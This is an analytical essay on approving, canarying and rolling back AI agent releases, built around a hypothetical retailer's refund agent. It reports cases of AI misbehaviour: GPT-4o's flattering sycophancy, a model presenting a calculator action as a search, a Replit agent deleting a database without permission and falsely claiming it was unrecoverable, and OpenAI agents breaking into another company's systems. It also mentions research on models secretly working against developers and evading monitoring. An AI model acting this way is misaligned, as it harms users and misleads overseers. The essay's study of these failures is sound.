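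One law requires the Qualified Person to have expert knowledge of a particular product, while the other has executives certify to the best of their knowledge. That could give executives a reason to stay uninformed, so the Act also makes them responsible for controls that ensure bad news reaches them. The retailer could copy this by having the refunds manager certify that reports of wrong refunds reach her within two days, and that she has checked this with a test case.

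Neither precedent fits an agent perfectly. A certified batch stays much the same until its expiry date, but an agent's hosted model may change after the signature. A sample of tablets is also good evidence about the rest of the batch, while easy conversations are little evidence of how an agent will handle difficult ones. There is no established profession of release approvers, with required training and a regulator who can suspend them, so a company that appoints one has to decide for itself what that person should know.

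### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

OpenAI sends the evidence to its Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company. The group receives one report on what a model can do and, if the model reaches a dangerous level of capability, another on the safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it can recommend deployment or stronger safeguards, or ask for more evidence. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

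The group can influence decisions but not veto them. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair, appoints members for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. However, when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group has the final say. That matters because the framework covers every frontier model released to outsiders, but covers smaller updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

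The board sits above the chief executive. In an update for the 2025 Paris summit on AI, OpenAI (2025) described a Safety and Security Committee of the board that can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The framework itself lets the committee review decisions and the board reverse them. A board that may reverse a decision differs from an approver who must sign first, because if the board learns of a problem after release, people are already using the model.

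Since the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI has required a safety review at three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. OpenAI says the advisory group "may" review the resulting determinations but doesn't specify when it must. The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. Who produces the evidence is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies.

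Under Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report together. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The officer also approves relevant decisions to deploy a model. The two executives send the report to the board and the Trust only after approving it, except in the cases that depend on competitors.

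Anthropic publishes one of these reports every three to six months, rather than one per version as with a certificate. Each report covers its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could wait about seven months for a report that covers it. A public model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed gets its own analysis sooner, so the delay mainly affects models with smaller capability gains.

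The policy is stronger on who sees the evidence. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models that could largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Since April, the Trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) record of policy changes.

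The outside reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive more than a month after the executives approved the report. Anthropic wants the review to happen earlier and may later require this.

OpenAI has worked with outside evaluators for years, and in November 2026 it agreed to give four organisations deeper access to its internal work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study questions such as whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether monitoring would detect this. They receive unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the study.

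According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics find the assessors' access much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even with full access, the assessors would be reviewers, and the chief executive would still give the approval.

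### What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a release signature. Before selling a high-risk AI system or putting it into service, its provider must draw up a signed declaration of conformity and keep it for ten years. The declaration identifies the system, states that it meets the Act's requirements, and gives the signer's name and function and on whose behalf they signed. The provider bears sole responsibility for issuing it, so the signature commits the company more than the individual. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses conformity itself. Outside bodies take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need an outside assessment.

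The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider can therefore describe expected updates in advance and make them later without a new assessment, which resembles a standing approval. This is much looser than having a certificate lapse after any change, however small, and it lets the provider judge first whether a change affects compliance.

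Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A refund agent would normally fall into neither category. If the retailer let the agent decide which customers may pay by instalments, however, the agent might be assessing creditworthiness, a listed use. If so, the retailer would also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

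For the most capable general models, the duties fall on companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible under the EU's code of practice for such models. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The California law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but does not require an outside audit.

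Two other California bills focus on those who check AI developers and their systems. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required auditors of AI systems to register with the state from January 2027 and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, and legislators often amend such bills heavily, so these texts are better read as proposals than as a guide to anyone's duties.

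The US government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It provides for internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the committee is to review the audit reports and enforce repairs, and that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

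CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later set dates, agreeing on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. As described, the auditor examines whether the controls work and does not sign for each release. This arrangement is closer to Sarbanes-Oxley than to the certification of a medicine batch, but it lacks Sarbanes-Oxley's criminal penalties.

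Companies and executives still face legal risk under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Such cases come after the harm and may take years, so they probably influence an approver less than a personal duty to sign would.

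Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is much closer to the retailer's case because it addresses organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they limit an agent's tools and permissions beforehand, divide responsibility clearly among staff and suppliers, test before deployment and introduce the agent gradually. It also recommends that they decide when a person must approve an action, such as a payment that is hard to reverse. The framework is voluntary and prescribes no form of release certificate, so a retailer that follows it still has to decide which named person answers for the release.

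## How much a canary can detect

Supporters of canary releases argue that real work exposes faults that prepared tests miss. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a design for overseeing AI systems in companies, claims that a change can do well on a curated test set yet perform worse on the long tail of real documents, and that only a live experiment will catch this. But a canary that receives a small share of the work also receives a small share of these unusual cases.

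### Sample sizes for the refund agent

In the first live stage of the retailer's plan, the candidate handles 400 conversations a day and a fresh copy of the incumbent handles another 400. Suppose the candidate makes wrong refunds in 0.8% of conversations, twice the incumbent's 0.4%. On average, the candidate would then make about three wrong refunds a day and the incumbent one or two. On roughly one day in six, the candidate would make fewer wrong refunds than the incumbent by chance.

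The retailer needs enough conversations to tell luck from a real difference. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula for the number of conversations in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

p and q are the two error rates, and 1.96 follows from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With p = 0.004 and q = 0.008, n is about 5,800, which takes 15 days to reach.

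Severe failures need a different calculation, because the retailer hopes to see none. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. The retailer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make the chance of seeing no failures less than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is p = 3/n, which is called the rule of three. To show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the retailer needs 30,000 conversations without one, which takes 75 days. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 conversations.

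| What the retailer wants to show | Conversations in each group | Days at 1% | Days at 5% | Days at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds have doubled, from 0.4% to 0.8% | 5,800 | 15 | 3 | Under 1 |
| They have risen by half, to 0.6% | 19,500 | 49 | 10 | 2 |
| They have risen by a quarter, to 0.5% | 70,300 | 176 | 35 | 7 |
| A severe failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, without a failure | 75 | 15 | 3 |
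| A severe failure is rarer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000, without a failure | 750 | 150 | 30 |

The first live stage lasts seven days, so it would detect a doubled error rate only about half the time. The second stage, with 14,000 conversations in each group, would detect it about 99% of the time. The canary still limits the damage while the retailer waits. In 15 days at 1%, a doubled error rate would cause about 24 extra wrong refunds, compared with 160 a day after full release.

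Published advice often assumes much shorter canaries. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24 to 48 hours while watching speed, error rates and user feedback. With a control group of the same size, the retailer would have about a 37% chance of detecting a doubling in wrong refunds using 5% of traffic for 24 hours, and 91% using 10% for 48 hours. A company with a tenth of the retailer's traffic would expect only one to three wrong refunds from its incumbent in that time, too few for a comparison. Two days is long enough to detect crashes and slow answers, but the advice doesn't carry over to rare mistakes.

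Extending the canary also creates problems, because the retailer's products, refund policy and customers' requests will probably change over 75 days. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that most research on canaries concerns ordinary software, and that the same methods have received little formal study for models whose inputs are shifting. A retrained model may have learned from the faulty data that made retraining seem necessary. The retailer also needs more conversations than the table shows if a few customers account for many of them.

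### What happens when a team keeps checking

Few teams would wait 15 days without looking at the results. They can look safely, but repeating the statistical test each time raises the risk of a false alarm, which is 5% only for a single test on a date fixed in advance. With five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the risk rises to about 14%, and with ten it rises to about 19%. It rises by less than 5 percentage points per added test because the tests share most of their data.

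Netflix's developers repeatedly ran the Mann-Whitney test in their canary program, Kayenta, to catch faults early, although the test is meant to be run once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) simulates the extreme case, testing after every new pair of measurements until each group has 5,000. Both groups' measurements came from the same distribution, so any alarm was false. In 100 simulations, the Mann-Whitney test gave 57 false alarms, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, another common one, gave 64, and the paper's own sequential test gave none.

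A sequential test demands stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk of a false alarm stays below 5% however often anyone checks. Lindon and colleagues put a band of uncertainty around each group's whole distribution of measurements, and raise an alarm when the two bands stop overlapping at some point. For a single look at n measurements, with an accepted error α, the band extends this far in each direction:

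√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

For unlimited looks, they use a wider band:

0.85 √((ln(1 + ln n) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)

With 5,000 measurements and α = 0.05, the first formula gives 0.019 and the second 0.039. Being able to check the results at any time therefore doubles the width of the band, so detecting a small difference takes about four times as much data. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), which reanalyses three Netflix experiments, describes the same tradeoff between statistical power and the chance to stop earlier.

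In one Netflix canary, a bug stopped several kinds of device from playing films, and the sequential test detected it in 11 seconds. In another, films took slightly longer to start, and the test detected the delay in about 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases. They chose to compare whole distributions because an average can hide a serious delay for users with slow connections.

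Netflix can work this quickly because measurements arrive constantly. Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that events from rarely used devices take longer. The retailer's wrong refunds are much rarer still. Their method tests the time between errors, and by their formula, a canary with 1% of traffic would take roughly seven months to detect a doubling of wrong refunds.

The retailer would do better with a test that compares counts directly, as Lindon and Malek do in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020). A simplified version needs only a pocket calculator:

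1. The retailer starts with a score of 1.
2. It multiplies the score by 4/3 for each wrong refund in the canary, and by 2/3 for each one in the control group.
3. It aborts the canary if the score reaches 20.

If the versions are equally good, the next wrong refund is equally likely to come from either group. The score's gains and losses balance on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the retailer can check it every morning without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If the candidate makes twice as many wrong refunds as the current version, the score typically reaches 20 after about 53 wrong refunds in the two groups combined, which takes 11 days. If it makes four times as many, the score reaches 20 after about 20 wrong refunds, which takes two or three days.

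This test can only stop bad candidates. To approve good ones, Lindon and colleagues add a second rule, which ends the canary once they are confident that any remaining difference is too small to matter. The retailer would need weeks of traffic to reach that point for wrong refunds. Statistical adjustment can shorten the wait. In *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), it clearly reduced the time a Netflix canary took. Fixed operational limits, such as the daily limits on wrong refunds in the retailer's plan, also allow constant monitoring. Lonkar accepts either these or a sequentially valid test.

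### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Better statistics don't help if the operator measures the wrong thing. The clearest published example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In its last test before a release, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and use of the product.

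For this update, the A/B test seemed to show that users liked the new model, and most prepared tests also looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either. It had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back a model with good results. It released the model and later said this was "the wrong call".

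OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It watched early usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

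The size of the A/B test was probably not the problem. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even one user in a thousand would have been 500,000 people. A larger test would have shown more precisely that users liked being flattered. Approval was also a poor measure because OpenAI was partly testing the model on the same kind of approval it had trained the model to win. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

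The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes a passage from OpenAI's first statement in which the company acknowledges that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user may enjoy it when ChatGPT agrees with them, but a month later regret the decision that the agreement encouraged.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as invented facts, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B results were good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer a model first to volunteers willing to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates; it had considered this one too minor to announce. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders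 can't tell whether any metric showed a warning sign.

The retailer could easily make the same mistake. A customer who receives a refund she isn't entitled to will probably rate the conversation highly, so a candidate that grants such refunds may score better than the incumbent on customer satisfaction. The retailer's plan has staff judge the refunds, which avoids the mistake only for faults that someone has told them to look for.

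### Failures that a larger canary can still miss

Some harm takes longer to appear than the canary lasts. If the candidate wrongly tells a customer that her warranty has expired, she may not discover the mistake until she speaks to the manufacturer six weeks later. By then the retailer has promoted the candidate. Adding customers to a seven-day stage would produce more such mistakes without revealing them any sooner.

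A canary can also miss faults that affect a small group of users. Suppose one conversation in 500 is in Finnish, and the candidate misreads one in ten of those. The first live stage will contain five or six Finnish conversations, with a 57% chance that the fault appears in none of them. After full release it would appear about eight times a day. More traffic helps, but slowly, and the overall error rate may barely move because so few customers are affected. If the retailer tries the candidate first on employees or volunteers, it may get no Finnish conversations.

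The rule of three assumes that cases arrive at random, which attackers don't. A fraudster with 20 accounts has only an 18% chance of having any of them in a 1% canary. Even if he finds a phrase that tricks the candidate into paying, he has good reason to wait, because the canary pays at most 50 euros per conversation and the full release pays up to 200. So a canary of 30,000 conversations without fraud would be weak evidence of what will happen when he starts trying.

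Other problems appear only at scale. If the candidate passes 10% of its conversations to staff, a 1% canary gives them 40 extra cases a day, which they may handle without complaint, but a full release would give them 4,000. The refund service might also slow down under the full load and fail to confirm payments in time, causing the agent to pay twice.

Anthropic had a related problem in 2025, when a change in traffic made an existing fault much more common. The company normally tries changes on small canary groups first. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a fault began sending 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its machines sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About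 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them to a routine change. It started rolling out a fix on 4 September, a month after the fault began.

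### The missing measurements

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how many faults in agents a staged release catches or misses. The closest is *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which followed 38 runs of an automated test gate over four weeks. The gate simulated customers' use of a language-model application, and its developers consider it effective at enforcing release discipline. But the gate ran before release, so the results don't show what a canary would have added.

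The evidence on canaries for agents therefore comes mainly from companies' accounts of individual failures. We can't estimate a detection rate from these accounts, because companies have much more reason to write about faults that users noticed than about faults that a canary stopped. The accounts do show what made faults hard to see. The three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reported that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

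The second of those faults, which repeatedly deleted reasoning in sessions that had been idle, passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from the engineers looking for it. InfoQ adds that employees and the public were using different builds. A canary lasting several days on the public version would have included many idle sessions, so it might have caught the fault if someone had been measuring forgetfulness or repetition.

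The third fault, the instruction to write less, would have been harder to catch. Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation. In a live comparison, a team would need about 3,800 scored tasks in each group to reliably tell a 67% success rate from a 70% one. It would also need a way to judge whether each task had succeeded, because users of a coding agent don't routinely report this.

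### What the defenders' remedies recover

Defenders of canaries accept many of these limits and combine canaries with other methods, such as shadow mode, which largely solves the problem of sample size. If the retailer copied all 40,000 daily conversations to the candidate, it would collect 30,000 in 18 hours without risking any customer's money. It could also include every Finnish conversation. But someone would still have to judge the candidate's proposed actions, and shadow mode can't reveal harm that would follow later.

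Replaying past cases gives similar numbers before the candidate receives any live input, and OpenAI has measured how well this works. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the model's last answer, and have the candidate write a new one. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur.

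OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and some errors were roughly ten times as large. When a behaviour had become much more or less common, the predictions were still substantially better than those from OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts. Replay would also have revealed a new fault before release, "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented the action as a search. OpenAI developed the method and tested it on its own models, but it fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions in advance, which makes those results more convincing.

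For the retailer, a typical error of this size could turn a true wrong-refund rate of 0.6% into an estimate of 0.4%. Replay is therefore better for finding new kinds of fault than for confirming a small difference in the rate of a known one. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and still relies on people who attack the model to find rarer dangers. Such attacks are also the best defence against fraudsters who wait, since the retailer can pay testers to try the attacks first.

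An agent is harder to replay because its tools would act on the world again. OpenAI dealt with this by having another language model imitate the tools. It used 120,000 recorded tasks that employees had given to coding agents based on GPT-5.4. The imitator had the original run, the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some other sources. Simulated runs passed for real ones in 49.5% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Before the imitator had these aids, the figure was 11.6%. The retailer could simulate its refund service in a similar way, though this might not work as well as it did for coding.

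Replay can also reveal some problems of scale. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes repeating recorded agent work at increasing load until the system reaches its capacity. This would show the retailer whether its servers and refund service could cope, but not whether its staff could handle 4,000 extra cases. The paper treats live traffic as a further test after release, because no recording fully matches it and users keep changing what they do.

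A third remedy is to give the candidate more of the risky work. If all severe failures occur in the 5% of conversations that involve a disputed delivery, an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is a rate of 1 in 500 among disputes. In that case, 1,500 disputes without a failure provide as much evidence as 30,000 conversations of all kinds. If the retailer sends 400 disputes a day to the candidate, it needs four days instead of 75. This exposes more customers to the worst failures, so an employee should approve each action. The method also works only for risks that the retailer has already identified, and the error rate among disputes doesn't represent the error rate in the agent's normal work.

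To catch harm that appears late, the retailer can delay each expansion until complaints about the previous stage have had time to arrive. Anthropic has promised similar "soak periods" for Claude Code changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. If most complaints about refused claims arrive within six weeks, a six-week wait would reveal many of them, but it would also delay every improvement. Alternatively, the retailer could release the candidate to most customers and keep 5% on the incumbent for another two months. It would still have a control group when the late complaints arrived, but most customers would already have been exposed to the fault.

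## How much rollback can undo

Once someone has spotted a bad candidate, the operator can stop it and restore the incumbent. Many teams therefore consider a release safe if they can reverse it quickly, which is reasonable for software that mainly answers requests. *The Rollback Is the Product*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that the payments company Stripe released new versions of its payment interfaces 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, while reliability stayed above 99.999%. Stripe has not said how many of those rollbacks were false alarms.

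The effects of an agent's actions can remain after its version is rolled back. Lonkar claims only that rollback restores the configuration, and warns that it cannot undo irreversible external actions. Ordinary software can also leave damage behind. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update long before all its customers' computers had recovered.

### What the mistakes cost before anyone stops them

Suppose the retailer's candidate makes wrong refunds in 2% of conversations, five times the incumbent's rate, and an engineer stops it after six hours. The retailer has about 10,000 conversations in that time.

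| | Conversations with the candidate | Wrong refunds | The incumbent would have made | Extra wrong refunds | Extra loss at 200 euros each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% canary | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 3,200 euros |
| Full release | 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 32,000 euros |

Rollback recovers none of this money. It only prevents further losses.

The extra harm also grows the longer the candidate runs, and most of that time usually passes before anyone suspects a fault. At full release, switching back in one minute instead of ten would prevent about four extra wrong refunds, while noticing the fault an hour earlier would prevent 27.

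People also lose time deciding whether an alarm is real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a limit on that time. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring flags a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause" the activity.

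The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. For Astra, the monitoring covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The rule is important because it requires staff to have evidence before they continue, whereas many organisations require evidence before they stop. But "expected to pause" still leaves the pausing to people, who may be slow.

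The retailer could have a program restore the incumbent automatically when the half hour runs out, because a false alarm would only delay the candidate. If the process took one hour instead of six, a full release would cause about 27 extra wrong refunds and a 10% canary would cause fewer than three. Automatic rollback helps only with faults that set off an alarm, and for most wrong refunds an employee has to recognise the mistake before the countdown can start.

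### What restores each kind of change

By the time the engineer stops the candidate, it may have changed several things that need different remedies.

| What has changed | Example | What restores it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's configuration | A new prompt or model | A switch to the old version | Nothing, if the old version still exists and works |
| The agent's memory | A note that a customer is entitled to a goodwill refund | A snapshot, or removal of the candidate's notes | Later notes based on a false one |
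| The organisation's records | Orders, stock levels, the structure of a database | A snapshot, a reversed edit or a reversible migration | Damage to changes that other people made later |
| The outside world | A refund paid, an email sent | A compensating action | Costs, delay and what people have learned |
| What others did in reliance | A customer threw away the faulty heater because the agent told her to | Often nothing | The customer's loss |

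Operators easily overlook the agent's memory, because restoring a prompt doesn't change it. Undoing everything except the memory can cause new mistakes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that information an agent retains may become stale when someone restores an earlier state of its environment. For example, if the retailer reclaims a 40-euro refund but leaves the note in memory that the refund was paid, the incumbent may refuse the customer's next valid claim.

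*AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores an agent's context and environment together, but keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use. The retailer could label each note with the version that wrote it. Staff could then withdraw the candidate's notes without deleting the incumbent's.

### Restoring records without losing later work

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the change must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the refund agent enters the wrong delivery address, having the old address in the log meets the first condition, but the third is no longer met once a courier has collected the parcel.

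Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else edits a file after the agent. In 48 small trials, they compared restoring a saved copy, restoring it only if the file was otherwise unchanged, and merging the two sets of edits. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later work. Merging preserved both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row added afterwards. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared the two states would have passed.

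These were small tests with made-up data, so they don't show how often restoration destroys later work. For the retailer, though, restoring last night's copy of the order database would remove both the candidate's mistakes and every order customers have placed since. Staff should instead use the log to reverse the candidate's changes one by one, and inspect any record that someone has edited after the candidate changed it.

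A new version may also need a migration, a change to the structure of a database. Suppose the incumbent stores refunds in euros and the candidate stores them in cents. If engineers convert the existing column to cents, the incumbent will read a 40-euro refund as 4,000 euros after a rollback. Paddo advises adding the new structure before removing the old one. The retailer would add a column for cents and keep both columns correct until it no longer needs the incumbent.

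Backups are of little use if staff think they can't restore them. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, without permission, then told him it couldn't be restored. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that the agent had made this up and that saved checkpoints had made it possible to reverse the deletion. Replit has since made the agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions. That should help, but the retailer's staff should know how to restore their records without asking the agent that damaged them.

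### An agent that may only do what it can undo

Undo can also make an agent better at its job. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system of agents that repairs cloud services, and measure how much it gains from being able to reverse a failed repair. A repair works like this:

1. The repairing agent records the state of the service. No other agent may change the service until the repair ends.
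2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. The system calculates a severity score from alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
4. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the service has crashed, an undo program reverses the commands, starting with the last.

Every permitted action must have an undo. The system rejects other actions or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

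Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in simulated cloud systems when it could undo a failed attempt before trying again. It solved three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had a single attempt. Retrying therefore helped little unless STRATUS first returned the system to a clean state. It also took longer, about 812 seconds per problem compared with 73 for a single attempt.

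Thirteen problems is a small sample. In eight problems from a second set of tests, STRATUS succeeded by restarting components, because the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues note that this may not work on real faults. They also acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an agent interacts with anything outside the system. The retailer could adopt their rule for stock records, but a refund agent that avoided every action without an exact undo could never pay a refund.

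### Compensating actions and their database origin

Databases group changes into transactions that take effect completely or not at all. If a program takes 40 euros from one account and crashes before adding them to another, the database restores the first account. This works for changes that take a fraction of a second, but a transaction that lasts for hours can slow the whole system or force other transactions to roll back too.

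In 1987 the computer scientists Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative, the saga. A saga divides the work into short transactions and gives each one a compensating operation (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026). If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating operations for the completed steps. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) specifies running them in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if the agent opens a store-credit account and pays 40 euros into it, the retailer has to remove the money before closing the account.

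Compensation differs from restoration because the original action still happened. If an agent issues a refund and then reclaims it, other people could see the result of the refund, and the records will show both actions.

The developer of a traditional saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it works, so Perera and colleagues' program logs every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it and then looks for an alternative tool. If both fail, it works backwards through the log, undoing each call with a compensating tool. To undo "book flight", for example, it runs "cancel flight" with the booking number from the log.

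In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With the program and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent succeeded in two of three runs, while the same kind of agent without the program failed in all three. When Perera and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4, a model with stronger reasoning, every method failed in every run. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but these results give no reason to expect that a stronger model will undo its earlier actions when a later step fails.

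The program also treats an action as having had no side effects if it finds no tool to compensate for it, which is dangerous. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that may need further work. In the retailer's case, no tool can unsend an email, so the program could report a successful rollback even though a stranger has a customer's address.

Compensation can also go wrong when a confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, and ran each with and without a fault. In the main study, the fault was that the action took effect but the agent never received the confirmation. Agents completed 83.5% of the runs without the fault, but when it occurred in tasks they could otherwise do, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of cases. Simply trying again duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials.

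One remedy is an idempotency key, a code that identifies one intended action so that the receiving service ignores repeated requests for it. In the three tasks whose services supported these keys, agents always recovered and never duplicated the action. Most of the other services ignored the keys, and duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of trials overall. The main study used two small open models, but the same gap between agents' ability to do a task and their ability to recover from a fault appeared in further tests with commercial models. The retailer needs these keys for compensating actions too, because otherwise a lost confirmation could lead it to reclaim the same refund twice.

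### When other people have relied on the mistake

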